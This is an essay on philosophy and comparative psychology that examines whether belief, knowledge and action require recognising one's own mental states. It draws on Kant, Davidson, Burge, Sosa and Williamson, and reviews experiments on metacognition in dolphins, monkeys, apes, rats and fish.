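Mivart thought that goodness required reflection too. In a passage that Huxley quoted in *Mr. Darwin's Critics*, Mivart denied any "real or formal goodness" to acts without "mental acts of conscious will directed towards the fulfilment of duty". In his view, such acts might have good results, which he called material goodness, but no moral worth of their own. He thought fear of punishment, hope of pleasure or personal affection could explain everything in animals that looked like morality.

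Huxley replied with the example of a man who sees someone struggling in the water and risks his life by leaping in. By Mivart's rule, the rescue has no goodness unless the man tells himself at the time that he is doing it purely because it is his duty. Huxley thought the person with the finest character does good without thinking about it, out of love for justice and mercy. He wrote that people who lived by Mivart's rule would become "unendurable prigs". He also compared the rescuer to a boy we call an arithmetician because he can do difficult sums, even though he doesn't know how he does them.

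The comparison with the boy is imperfect because a sum is correct whatever the boy was thinking, while the goodness of a rescue depends partly on its motive. We would think less of a man who jumped in only for a reward. The rescuer is a much stronger example because his motive is a good one. He wants the other person to live, which is a first-order desire about somebody else. He can act on that desire without noticing that he has it or considering whether the rescue is his duty.

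Mivart might have answered that the rescuer has spent years becoming the kind of person who jumps in, much as Huxley's gamekeeper once thought through the steps he now takes without thinking. That would account for some rescuers, though it means giving up the rule as Huxley quoted it. It cannot account for people whose sympathy leads them to act better than their principles would. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong and that his duty is to turn Jim in. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck deserves credit because he responds to Jim as a fellow human being, even though he could not explain why that matters.

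Huxley went on to ask whether anyone who had owned a dog would deny that animals can act from affection. When Mivart explained such acts by fear, pleasure or affection, Huxley answered that the same motives explain everything people do, including acts of conscience, since the approval of one's conscience is a pleasure. That argument is weak, because the pleasure that follows an act need not have been its aim. The rescuer may be pleased afterwards that the man is alive, but he is pleased because he cared about the man.

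Aquinas had separated two questions that Mivart and Huxley tended to treat as one. He thought that praise and blame belong only to acts done with perfect knowledge of the end, because only then could the agent have deliberated and done otherwise. The contemporary philosopher Mark Rowlands makes a similar distinction, arguing that an animal can act for moral reasons, such as concern for another's suffering, without being responsible for what it does. A dog that pulls a child from a river out of affection may be doing something good, even if it would make no sense to blame another dog for staying on the bank.

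## Which capacities require recognising one's own mental states?

A dog may pull a child from a river because it wants the child out of the water, without thinking about its own wanting. Several philosophers would disagree, because they hold that a creature unable to think about its own mental states does not really believe or want anything, however cleverly it behaves. If they are right, no creature could think before it was able to reflect on its own mental states.

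### Kant's letter to Herz

In April 1789 the philosopher Salomon Maimon sent Immanuel Kant a long manuscript about Kant's theory of knowledge, and Kant's former student Marcus Herz wrote to ask for a few lines endorsing it. According to Stepanenko (2023), in *Correspondencia entre Kant, Maimon y Herz*, Kant nearly returned it unread, but he read the first two sections and answered Herz on 26 May.

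In his answer, Kant imagined himself as an animal. His sensations, linked by association, could still "carry on their play in an orderly fashion" (as translated in *Kantian Ethics and our Duties to Nonhuman Animals*). They could influence his feelings and desires without his being aware of them. He might even be conscious of each one separately. But he would not be aware that they belonged together as representations of one object, so he would know nothing through them.

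Kant argued that knowing an object takes more than having a series of sensations. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he contrasted two thoughts that someone might have while carrying something such as a stone. The first, that when he carries it he feels weight, concerns only which sensations have gone together in him, and association could connect those. The second, that the stone is heavy, is about the stone itself, whoever is carrying it. Kant thought that to reach the second thought, a mind must unite its representations under the concept of an object, and that only a self-conscious mind can do this. He therefore held that the "I think" must be *able* to accompany all of one's representations, though people need not always be thinking about themselves.

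Kant had held a similar view since 1762, when he wrote that an ox can clearly represent the door of its stall but denied that animals judge. Naragon explains in *Kant on Descartes and the Brutes* that Kant thought judging depends on the ability to think about one's own representations.

Kant's argument resembles T. H. Green's later argument about relations and is open to the same objection. Representations must come together in one mind, but it does not follow that this mind must be able to recognise them as its own.

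Scholars disagree about how much Kant meant to deny to animals. Stepanenko takes the letter to say that an animal's sensations prompt it to act but do not represent objects. In *Kant on Animal Consciousness*, Colin McLear argues that Kant could accept that animals perceive objects while denying that they ascribe those perceptions to themselves. A logic textbook based on Kant's lectures, though not written by Kant himself, supports McLear. It states that animals are acquainted with objects and can compare them, and denies only that they do so "with consciousness". If McLear is right, a dog could see where the stick is without having the demanding kind of knowledge Kant was describing.

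### Davidson's argument from surprise

Donald Davidson argued that a creature cannot believe anything unless it has the concept of belief. *Racionalne životinje*, a Bosnian translation of his essay "Rational Animals", discusses a story by the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak, but at the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple. The dog does not notice and stands barking at the oak. Malcolm thought we would be right to say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

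Davidson asked what the dog is supposed to believe. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and it is hard to make sense of asking whether the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree. He also doubted that the dog could have a belief about a tree without many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and need water. He admitted that these points do not prove that thought requires language. They may show only that our words fit a dog's beliefs badly.

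His main argument was about surprise. If I believe there is a coin in my pocket and find the pocket empty, I am surprised. A loud bang could startle me whatever I believed, but an empty pocket can surprise me only if I expected something else. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A creature has beliefs only if it is capable of surprise.
2. To be surprised, it must be aware of a contrast between what it believed and what it now finds.
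3. To be aware of that contrast, it must grasp that its earlier belief was false.
4. It cannot grasp this without the concept of belief.
5. Therefore, a creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.

Davidson added that only creatures with language have this concept. In the course notes *Donald Davidson*, Murphy illustrates the idea with two monkeys that scream when they see a lion. If one reacts to a lion in poor light as if it were a gazelle, the other can notice the wrong reaction and may begin to respond to mistakes as mistakes. A monkey living alone could make the same mistake and suffer for it, but Davidson thought it could never realise that it had been mistaken.

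### Can an expectation fail without a thought about belief?

The second premise is doubtful, because a creature can compare what it expected with what happened without thinking about its expectation. Suppose a monkey has learned that juice follows a light about eight times in ten, and its brain stores this as an expected value of 0.8. One day the light comes on and no juice follows. A standard learning rule subtracts the expected value from the outcome, then corrects the expectation by some fraction of the difference, here a quarter:

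error = 0 − 0.8 = −0.8

new expected value = 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.8) = 0.6

In the 1990s the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues found that certain dopamine cells in monkeys' brains fire less at the moment when expected juice fails to arrive, much as this rule predicts. The rule compares the amount of juice expected with the amount received, without representing the expectation as something the monkey believed.

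A failed expectation differs from a startle because it depends on what the creature had learned, which counts against Davidson replying that a creature like this is only startled. He could instead reserve "surprise" for cases in which someone thinks about having been wrong. Surprise in that sense does require the concept of belief, but the first premise becomes much harder to accept. It is not obvious why a creature that expects juice, looks for it and corrects its expectation must also be able to think about its own mistake before it can believe anything.

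Davidson also discussed Arthur, a "superdog" from another planet invented by the philosopher Donald Weiss. Arthur lives alone and has no language. He heats a piece of shiny metal and tries to hammer it into shape, but it has not softened. After sitting still for fifteen minutes, he builds a much bigger fire, which works. Davidson thought that if Arthur was surprised, he must have had reflective thoughts. Yet Arthur could have spent those fifteen minutes thinking only about metal and fire, since the thought "This one needs more heat" would have been enough to solve his problem.

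Morgan tried to produce surprise in real dogs. He tied a thread to a stick or another toy and repeatedly drew it towards himself, so that the dogs would associate its movement with him. He then passed the thread round the leg of a chair, which made the toy move in the opposite direction. He saw no signs of surprise.

Romanes had reported the opposite. While one of his dogs was playing with a dry bone, he moved the bone with a thread, and the dog showed surprise and uneasiness that grew into dread. Morgan tried a similar experiment on many dogs. Only a timid puppy showed fear, and it reacted in much the same way to anything people threw or rolled towards it.

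The two men tested slightly different expectations. A bone that moves by itself is unlike any bone the dog has met, while Morgan's stick only changed direction. His dogs may never have learned to expect a particular direction, or they may have noticed the change without showing it. Researchers now often measure how long an animal looks at an unexpected result. In 2002, for example, Rebecca West and Robert Young reported that pet dogs looked longer when a screen was removed to reveal the wrong number of treats. But even clear surprise in a dog would not settle whether Davidson was right, because the dog might be thinking only that bones do not behave like that.

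Children are a more serious difficulty for Davidson. A three-year-old can say that the biscuits are in the cupboard, go and look there, and be disappointed. Yet most children of that age fail the standard tests of whether they understand that people can have false beliefs. If they lack the concept of belief, Davidson's conclusion implies that they believe nothing about the biscuits. He could reply that they have a simpler form of the concept, as some experiments with infants suggest. But the simpler he makes the concept, the less reason he has to deny that animals have it.

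### Being right or wrong without thinking about it

The American philosopher Tyler Burge argued in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) that a creature can represent the world accurately or inaccurately without representing the difference between the world and its own view of it. He rejected inferences like the one that may make Davidson's first premise seem attractive: beliefs can be true or false, so a believer must understand that they can be.

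His main evidence came from the science of perception. Suppose a cat sees a mouse 8 centimetres long from 2 metres away, and later a rat 16 centimetres long from 4 metres away. For small angles, the angle an animal takes up in the cat's view is about its length divided by its distance. This is 8 ÷ 200 = 0.04 radians for the mouse and 16 ÷ 400 = 0.04 radians for the rat, so their images on the cat's retina are the same size. The cat's visual system can still determine which animal is larger by combining image size with other information about distance. Psychologists call this *size constancy*.

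The cat therefore perceives something about the mouse that goes beyond its own sensations, which Kant thought required self-consciousness. If the cat's visual system represents the mouse as 4 metres away, it will also represent the mouse as twice its real length. That perception is inaccurate even if the cat has no idea of accuracy. Golob makes a related point in *What Do Animals See?* about a cat that adjusts its leap as a mouse moves, and cites Burge's remark that the view opposed to his seems "empirically refuted".

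That verdict is fair if the opposing view is that animals without concepts cannot perceive objects, but it does not refute a claim about a more reflective achievement. McLear's *Animals and Objectivity* distinguishes five senses in which a representation can be objective. In one sense, a state is objective if merely being in it does not make it correct, and the cat's perception meets this condition. The most demanding sense, "reflective objectivity", requires the subject to be able to state some condition that its representation meets and to know that the representation meets it. A cat presumably cannot do that, but seeing how big the mouse is does not require it.

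Burge extended the argument to belief. Beliefs have a structure that lets a thinker combine them in inferences, so a creature needs more than perception to have them. But it can draw a conclusion about mice from two beliefs about mice. In an ancient example attributed to the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, a hunting dog comes to a place where three roads meet. It sniffs two, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing. The dog may just have a habit of trying the next road. But if it reasons that the quarry took one of the three roads and did not take either of the first two, its premises are all about the quarry and the roads, not its own mental states.

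In 1895 Lewis Carroll published a puzzle that suggests inference cannot always require a thought about one's own reasoning. In it, a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but refuses to draw the conclusion until he has also accepted that the premises support it. Once he adds that as a premise, he can ask whether the enlarged set supports the conclusion, and so on forever. At some point a thinker has to move from premises to conclusion without first judging that the move is a good one.

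### Stepping back from an impulse

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard argued that people need reasons because they can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. Suppose a man has written an angry email and wants to send it. Once he asks himself whether he should, the strength of his anger doesn't settle the matter, and he needs a reason he can endorse on reflection. Korsgaard thought the same is true of belief, because we can also ask whether to accept what our senses incline us to believe. Other animals, in her view, attend to the world and not to their own impulses, so they never face such questions. She has nonetheless argued at length that people have duties to them.

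The man with the email needs to recognise his anger if he is asking whether to trust it. But people often act for a reason without asking any such question. Huxley's rescuer leaps into the water because someone is drowning, and he need not have thought of that as a reason. The rats that pressed a lever less once they found its pellets disgusting were also responding to something that counted against pressing.

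Korsgaard could answer that the rescuer is able to step back, even if he does not do so this time. That ability explains why we can ask him to defend what he did, and why persuasion might lead him to act differently another time. It does not explain why he jumped in, since someone who lacked it might have jumped in for the same reason. Korsgaard's account therefore works better for deliberation and responsibility than for acting for reasons in general. Even deliberation may not always involve looking inwards, as Watson's objection to Frankfurt suggests. The man with the email may ask only whether it would hurt his colleague.

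Hilary Kornblith raised a more general objection in *On Reflection* (2012). Philosophers often say that we should reflect on our beliefs because unreflective ones may come from unreliable sources. Kornblith pointed out that reflection may be unreliable too. If a belief cannot be knowledge until we have checked it, the belief that it passed the check needs its own check, and so on without end. If we may instead trust reflection without checking it, because it is in fact reliable, we need a further reason to deny that a belief from reliable perception can also be knowledge without being checked.

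How much reflection improves a person's beliefs depends on how well it picks out the false ones. Suppose someone has 100 beliefs, of which 80 are true. A careful review leads her to give up 15 of the false ones and 4 of the true ones. She keeps 76 true beliefs and 5 false ones, so about 94% of her remaining beliefs are true. If she instead gave up a quarter of her true beliefs and a quarter of her false ones, she would keep 60 true beliefs and 15 false ones. The proportion of true beliefs would still be 80%, although she would probably feel more confident.

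There is evidence that people can be this poor at reviewing their own minds. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it. Kornblith's regress shows that reflection cannot be what makes every belief trustworthy, but neither the regress nor this study shows that reflection is usually worthless.

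### Knowing without knowing that one knows

Ernest Sosa tried to give reflection a place without making all knowledge depend on it. He compared a believer to an archer. A skilful shot can still hit the target by luck, if one gust of wind blows the arrow off course and a second blows it back. Sosa called a shot *apt* if it hits the target because of the archer's skill. Likewise, a belief is apt if it is true because of the believer's competence, and Sosa called apt belief *animal knowledge*.

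*Reflective knowledge* also requires an understanding of how one knows. A boy who grew up near a wood may recognise a wren by its song, and be right because he has a good ear, without ever wondering how he does it. An experienced birdwatcher may also know that she is good at recognising wrens and that the song is close enough to hear clearly, so she can tell when not to trust her ear, for instance on a windy day. Kornblith objected that her view of her own competence is just another belief, which some ability of hers produces reliably or unreliably. That seems right, and it means that reflective knowledge is largely animal knowledge about oneself, though it can still be useful.

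If Sosa is right, the boy can know that he is hearing a wren without knowing that he knows it. Small children are a simpler case, because they know where the biscuits are before they have the concept of knowledge. Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that even an adult who has that concept and reflects carefully can know something without knowing that she knows it, which some philosophers have denied.

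His argument relies on our senses being inexact. Suppose a woman is looking at a distant tree that is 20 metres tall, and she can judge its height by eye only to within 3 metres. If the tree's real height is within 3 metres of some height, she cannot know that it is not that height. Suppose also that whenever she knows something, she knows that she knows it.

1. She knows that the tree is not 5 metres tall, because it is obviously much taller.
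2. By the assumption, she knows that she knows this.
3. She also knows the limits of her eyesight. If the tree were 8 metres tall, she would not know that it was not 5.
4. From steps 2 and 3 she can deduce, and so come to know, that the tree is not 8 metres tall.
5. By the same reasoning she can come to know that it is not 11 metres tall, then not 14, not 17 and not 20.

But the tree *is* 20 metres tall, and nobody can know something false. Williamson concluded that the assumption is wrong.

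In a simple model without the assumption, the woman knows something about the tree's height only if it would still be true were the tree up to 3 metres taller or shorter. She then knows that the tree is more than 10 metres tall if its height is more than 13, and knows that she knows this only if its height is more than 16. If the tree is 15 metres tall, she knows that it is taller than 10. But for all she can tell it might be only 12, in which case she would not know that it is taller than 10, so she does not know that she knows.

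Philosophers still dispute the argument. In 2009 Jérôme Dokic and Paul Égré replied that the margin of 3 metres applies only to what the woman knows by sight. In step 4 she learns that the tree is not 8 metres tall by reflecting on what she knows, not by looking. The margin does not apply to that knowledge, so she cannot repeat the reasoning to reach 11 metres, and step 5 fails. An ideally reflective adult might then always know what she knows. The boy and the small children would still know things without knowing that they know them.

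### How much self-representation is enough?

Whether a capacity requires recognising one's own mental states depends on what the capacity is for. A creature can represent itself without recognising itself. Rowlands (2016), in *Are animals persons?*, uses an example from the philosopher David Kaplan, in which a man sees a reflection in a shop window and thinks "That man's pants are on fire!" He is thinking about himself, but he will not reach for water until he realises that he is the man in the reflection. Similarly, to recognise a mental state of one's own, one has to represent it as one's own.

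Many capacities do not require a creature to recognise its own mental states. Some require no information about its mind, and others require only a signal that varies with the mind's state, as a fuel gauge varies with the fuel. An animal that declines a test when it is unsure may be relying only on such a signal.

Justifying a belief is the clearest case of a capacity that requires recognising one's own mental states. Someone who says it rained last night and points to the wet grass is giving evidence about the weather, but to explain why she *thinks* it rained, she has to identify her belief and say what it is based on. Planning is a less clear case, because only some plans involve thinking about one's own mental states. A man who has just eaten may buy food for tomorrow because he knows he will be hungry again, which involves thinking about his own future state. But he could plan to cross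 a river by thinking only about the river, the boat and where he is standing.

The table gives the least self-representation that would be enough for each capacity. A particular person or animal may well use more.

| Capacity | Least self-representation that suffices | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminating | None | The creature only has to respond differently to different things. |
| Learning | None | An expectation about juice can change when the juice fails to arrive. |
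| Planning | Its own position and what its body can do | It has to work out which actions are open to it from where it is. Planning for a future desire may take more. |
| Inferring | None | The premises can all be about the world, and a demand to endorse every step leads to Carroll's regress. |
| Correcting an error | A signal that the result differs from what it expected | The signal can change the next attempt without any thought of having been wrong. |
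| Seeking missing information | A signal that varies with how much it knows | A weak signal can trigger a search. The creature need not think "I don't know". |
| Reporting confidence | A signal of reliability that it can express | A bet or a number can follow the signal. Understanding the report as being about one's own belief takes reflective recognition. |
| Justifying a belief | Reflective recognition of the belief | The question is why one holds it. Giving evidence for the fact itself requires less. |
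| Revising a goal | None | An outcome can lose its value, as the pellets did for the rats. Asking whether one ought to have the goal takes reflective recognition. |

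## How have experimenters tested whether animals know their own states?

An animal cannot say that it is unsure, but an experimenter can give it a way to decline a test. In an opt-out test, the animal can either take a test for a large reward or decline it for a smaller but certain one. If it takes the test and fails, it gets nothing or has to sit through a dull wait. If the animal mostly declines the tests it would have failed, its choices depend on something that varies with how well it would do, but it is difficult to find out what that is.

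Hampton's *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* explains the difficulty with two hypothetical questions put to a psychologist. A friend asks whether she could answer his six-year-old's question about psychology. She says yes, but anyone who knew her job could have said the same. A colleague then asks whether she remembers the title of B. F. Skinner's first book. To answer, she has to try to recall it, which nobody else can do for her. Only the second answer relies on privileged access. An animal might decline a test for either kind of reason.

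### Natua and the third paddle

In 1995 J. David Smith and his colleagues published the first study of whether an animal knows its own states, with a bottlenose dolphin called Natua. They played him one tone at a time. Half the tones were 2,100 hertz and called for one paddle. The others were from 1,200 to 2,099 hertz and called for a second paddle. A third paddle let him skip a tone and go straight to an easy one.

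Smith, Jackson and Church (2019), in *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty*, report that Natua could tell the tones apart up to about 2,080 hertz. He used the third paddle most at around 2,085 hertz, less than an eighth of a semitone below the high tone. Near that point he swam slowly, waggled his head or worked his jaw. Observers who did not know the pitch rated these behaviours, and their ratings of his hesitation followed the same curve as his use of the third paddle. People who took a similar test behaved almost exactly as he did.

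Hampton thinks Natua could have done this without introspection. He might have learned that tones in a certain range tend to lead to bad outcomes, or learned to press the third paddle whenever he hesitated. Or he may have pressed the third paddle because his tendency to press either of the others was weaker.

To see how the last explanation could work, suppose an animal always makes its strongest response. The strength of "low" or "high" is the share of times that response has been rewarded after tones that sounded like the current one. Skipping has a fixed strength of 0.6, because it leads to an easy reward a little later.

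| How the tone sounds | Strength of "low" | Strength of "high" | Strength of skipping | What the animal does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | Answers "low" |
| Low | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Answers "low" |
| Slightly low | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Answers "low" |
| Borderline | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Skips |
| High | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Answers "high" |

If the five kinds of tone are equally common and the animal has to answer every time, it will be right on (1.0 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.9) ÷ 5 = 80% of trials. If it can skip trials, it will be right on 3.5 ÷ 4 = 87.5% of those it answers. Just by picking the largest of three numbers, it declines the hard trials and does better on the ones it accepts, as an animal that knew it was unsure would. Spence explained the choice of the larger square in much the same way.

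### Can association explain the results?

Smith's group tried to prevent monkeys from learning which stimuli tended to lead to penalties. In experiments led by Justin Couchman, monkeys completed several trials before receiving the rewards and penalties for all of them together. The monkeys still declined the hardest trials, and Couchman's team concluded that the animals were monitoring their own decisions. *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?* (Le Pelley, 2012) then showed that a simple associative model of learning from rewards could reproduce the main results, along with several others that researchers had thought such models could not explain.

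Smith and colleagues call these models "psychologically empty" because they could fit the choices of a person who was plainly thinking about her own doubts just as well. This is a fair objection to treating a good fit as proof that monkeys learn by association. But the models' fit also makes the monkeys' choices weaker evidence of metacognition, since a rule that involves no self-monitoring can produce them.

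They have a better argument about the tones at Natua's limit. Someone in the shower who wonders whether the phone is ringing does not think she has heard a special kind of sound that might be a phone. Similarly, Natua could hardly have learned to avoid a third kind of tone if he could not tell it from the high one. This counts against the idea that he was avoiding a particular range of pitches, but not against the calculation above, in which the animal skips because two responses are equally weak and does not need to classify the tone as borderline.

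In 2007 Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace tested whether monkeys could carry the skill over to a new task. They trained monkeys to judge pictures and then bet either a few or many tokens on each answer before finding out whether it was right. The monkeys bet more on their correct answers, and kept doing so when the task changed from judging what they saw to remembering it, so they cannot have been relying on habits tied to particular pictures. But they were also slower when they were wrong, so they may have learned to bet low after a slow answer.

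### Declining a test before it appears

Hampton had already avoided that problem in an experiment with rhesus monkeys, published in 2001. A monkey saw a picture on a screen and then waited. Hampton had lengthened the wait until the monkeys were often wrong but still did better than chance. After the wait, but before any test pictures appeared, the monkey could take the test or decline it. If it took the test and picked out the picture it had seen, it got a favourite food. If it declined, it always got a less attractive food. On some trials it had to take the test.

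The monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose than on the ones they had to take, which means that their choices reflected the state of their memory. Suppose a monkey remembers the picture on 60 trials out of 100 and guesses among four options on the rest. If it has to take every test, it will get 60 right from memory and about 10 by luck, or 70%. If it declines tests at random, it will still get about 70% of the ones it takes right. But if it declines half of the tests on which it has forgotten the picture, it will take 80 and get about 65 right, or 81%.

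Hampton also ran trials in which no picture appeared at the start, and the monkeys declined nearly all of them. They also declined more often after longer waits. He used new pictures every day, so no picture could become a signal to decline.

The monkeys chose whether to take the test before it appeared, so no test picture could attract them, and they could not notice themselves hesitating between pictures. Hampton tentatively concluded that introspection was the most likely remaining explanation. He mentioned one other possibility: a monkey could tell from its posture or arousal whether it was attentive, and decline the test when it was not. But this would explain the trials with no picture only if seeing a picture is what makes the monkey attentive.

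"Introspection" can mean several things here. In Hampton's most modest version, the monkey detects that a memory is present without knowing its content, which is closer to reading a fuel gauge than to thinking "I remember". In a richer version, it calls up the picture and judges by how vivid it is. In the richest, it recollects the occasion of seeing the picture.

In a later experiment, *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* (Templer, Brown and Hampton, 2018), monkeys were asked which of two pictures had come first in a list. They declined the test more often when few pictures had separated the two, which made it harder, so they could apparently monitor their memory of a relation as well as of single pictures. Great apes have done less well when they had to choose before the memory test whether to take it. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024) note in *Metacognition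 in nonhuman primates* that, in experiments with orangutans and gorillas, only one animal in each avoided difficult tests under this condition.

### Risk instead of doubt

Carruthers accepts that monkeys make flexible decisions. He argues that beliefs and desires of different strengths are enough to explain the results, though he does not think association is. Suppose a monkey is 60% sure that the left-hand line is the longer one. A right answer has a value of 10, and the wait after a wrong answer has a value of −8. Answering "left" is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8. If declining the test is worth 4, the monkey should decline. If it were 80% sure, answering would be worth 6.4, and it should answer. The choice depends on how confident the monkey is about the lines, but the monkey does not have to think about its own confidence.

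The same approach works for Hampton's experiment. A monkey that wants the better food can search its memory for a fact about the screen, namely what had appeared on it. If nothing comes to mind, the monkey expects to do badly on the test and takes the guaranteed reward.

In 2008 Carruthers also suggested that some animals have a mechanism that makes them hold back and look for more information when two plans are almost equally strong. Smith and his colleagues replied that a mechanism that assesses the animal's own thinking is exactly what they mean by metacognition. Carruthers and Williams answer in *Comparative Metacognition* (2019) that a process can control another without representing it. Attention controls perception, for example, but nobody considers attention a thought about perceiving. Part of this dispute is about the meaning of "metacognition". If it means monitoring or controlling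 one's own thinking, Carruthers's mechanism qualifies, but the mechanism still involves no reflective recognition, because the animal does not represent its indecision as its own.

The two sides sometimes make different predictions. Capuchin monkeys rarely declined hard choices between two answers, although they readily learned to use a "middle" response for pictures of medium density. Some researchers took this to mean that capuchins lack metacognition. Carruthers and J. Brendan Ritchie suggested instead that the monkeys mind risk less, since an animal that guesses between two answers wins half the time. When Michael Beran and his colleagues raised the number of answers to six, so that a guess would succeed only about one time in six, the capuchins began to decline the harder trials, though still fairly seldom.

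Carruthers and Williams also describe an experiment on people by Toby Nicholson and colleagues. Adults with and without autism did an opt-out task like the monkeys', and a second task in which they said how confident they were. Scores on the two tasks were almost completely unrelated. The autistic adults did as well as the others on the first task but worse on the second. People can evidently do the monkeys' task without much of the ability they need to report their confidence. Carruthers and Williams admit that there might be two separate kinds of metacognition. If so, the monkeys' kind looks less like an early stage of ours.

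### Looking before choosing

Opt-out tests usually take a lot of training, but in 2001 Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter devised a test that takes very little. They hid food in one of several opaque tubes, sometimes in view of the subject and sometimes behind a screen. Before choosing a tube, the subject could bend down and look through it. Children, chimpanzees and orangutans looked more often when they had not seen where the food went. Rhesus monkeys later did the same.

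Response competition is again a possible explanation, because an animal that has seen the food go into a tube may reach for that tube too quickly to look first. If so, a better reward should make the animal reach sooner and look less. Apes instead did more needless looking when the reward was better, as a traveller may check again for a passport she knows she packed. When experimenters made it harder to look, apes and macaques cut down mainly on needless looking, whereas capuchins cut down on both needless and necessary looking. *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques* (2024) found the pattern outside the laboratory, though less clearly. Of nine monkeys that looked mostly when they needed to, five did less needless looking when it took more effort, and the difference was statistically significant in three.

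These results are hard to explain by habit, but Carruthers thinks that curiosity can explain them. In his view, a curious animal is in a state directed at a question, such as where the food is, and that state makes it look. The animal does not also need to think that it lacks knowledge.

Chimpanzees can also reconsider a choice. Cathal O'Madagain and his colleagues let them look through a window at the food in each of two boxes and choose one, then turned the boxes so that a lens in another window made the smaller piece look larger. When the two views conflicted, chimpanzees and five-year-old children checked from above before making a final choice, but three-year-olds did not. In a 2025 study, *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Hanna Schleihauf, Jan Engelmann and their colleagues gave chimpanzees evidence that food was in one box, then evidence that it was in another. The chimpanzees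 tended to switch when the new evidence was stronger, for example when they had heard something rattle in the first box but could see food in the second. They also took account of discoveries that undermined earlier evidence, such as finding that a stone had made the rattle.

Schleihauf and her colleagues concluded that chimpanzees weigh their evidence reflectively. The chimpanzees' performances are the most sophisticated in this line of research, and a fixed preference for one kind of clue would not produce them. But a chimpanzee that thinks "That noise was only a stone" is thinking about the box, and it can stop expecting food there without thinking about why it used to.

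### What does a confidence signal represent?

Brain recordings might show what an animal is monitoring. In 2008 Adam Kepecs and his colleagues reported recordings from rats that had to smell a mixture of two odours and go left or right according to which was stronger. The reward for a correct choice came after a delay. During the delay, many cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, fired at rates that depended on how likely the rat was to have chosen correctly.

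The cells responded to more than the difficulty of the mixture. Suppose a rat's sense of smell is a little unreliable, and it registers a mixture that is 70% odour A as anything from about 48% to 92%. When it chooses correctly, it has usually registered something close to 70%, about 20 points from the 50% boundary. When it makes a mistake, it has registered slightly less than 50%, no more than about 2 points from the boundary. With a harder mixture of 55%, it might typically register 60% when it is right and 44% when it is wrong, which are 10 and 6 points from the boundary. So as mixtures get easier, the distance from the boundary grows for correct choices and shrinks for mistakes. The cells' activity followed this pattern, and so did the rats' behaviour. In another version of the task, the rats could give up waiting and start a new trial, and they did so more often when this distance would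 have been small.

The signal provided privileged access in the sense that it carried information an outsider could not get from the mixture alone. An observer who knew the mixture was 70% odour A would not know that the rat had registered 48% on this trial. But a signal can carry information about the rat's state without representing it as the rat's state. This one might equally well mean "This smell is close to the middle", which is a claim about the smell. In the parallel dispute about language models, *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) makes the general point that one state can vary with another without being about it.

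If an animal used the same signal to express doubt about smells, sights and memories, the signal would be harder to interpret as a claim about any one kind of thing. The evidence for such a general signal is mixed. Kornell's monkeys transferred their betting from one kind of task to another, but Subias and colleagues describe a study in which monkeys' confidence was more consistent within memory or within perception than between the two.

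*Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* (2022) helps address the worry that animals judge their confidence by how slowly they answered. The monkeys showed their confidence by how long they would wait for a reward. Their waiting was normally unrelated to how quickly they had answered, and became related only when the experimenters disrupted part of the prefrontal cortex. The monkeys had therefore been relying on something other than their own speed, and used speed when they could no longer rely on it. In other experiments, switching off certain frontal areas impaired monkeys' bets about their memories but left the memories intact. Confidence therefore depends on processes that are partly separate from those that produce the answer or memory being judged.

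Monkeys' confidence in their memories can be wrong. Hampton (2019), in *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight*, cites an experiment in which monkeys were more confident about high-contrast pictures than about fainter ones, although they remembered both equally well. At least some of their confidence therefore came from how the pictures looked rather than from the memories themselves. People make similar mistakes.

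### Marks in mirrors

The best-known test of self-awareness in animals concerns mirror recognition rather than doubt. In 1970 the American psychologist Gordon Gallup let chimpanzees get used to a mirror, then anaesthetised them and put red dye on their faces where they could not see it directly. When they woke and saw their reflections, they touched the marks, but monkeys given the same test did not.

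The division between apes and monkeys has since become less clear. Rajala, Reininger and colleagues (2010), in *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror*, found that rhesus monkeys with surgical head implants used a mirror to examine themselves, although the species generally fails Gallup's test. In 2019 Masanori Kohda and colleagues put a brown mark on the throats of four cleaner wrasse, small fish that eat parasites off other fish. Three scraped their throats on a surface after seeing the mark in a mirror. Gallup was among those who doubted that the fish recognised themselves. A brown spot looks rather like a parasite, and a fish might scrape because it has seen one on what it takes to be another fish. But the fish did not scrape when the mark was transparent, or when it was brown and there was no mirror.

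Even if the wrasse do recognise themselves, they are recognising their bodies. A fish could learn from the mirror that the spot is on its own throat without any idea that it sees or believes anything. Rhesus monkeys, by contrast, do well in Hampton's memory test but badly in Gallup's mirror test. Passing one test is therefore little evidence that an animal would pass the other.

### Which designs rule out the most?

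Hampton compared several experiments by asking what other than introspection could explain each result. Besides those already described, he included one by Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal in which rats could decline, before the test began, to judge the length of a sound.

| Experiment | Learned link to particular stimuli or conditions | Reaction to its own hesitation or slowness | Competition between responses |
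|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin and tones | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Rhesus monkeys and tubes | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
| Rats and lengths of sound | Possible | Unlikely | Ruled out |
| Monkeys betting tokens | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |
| Hampton's monkeys | Ruled out | Unlikely | Ruled out |

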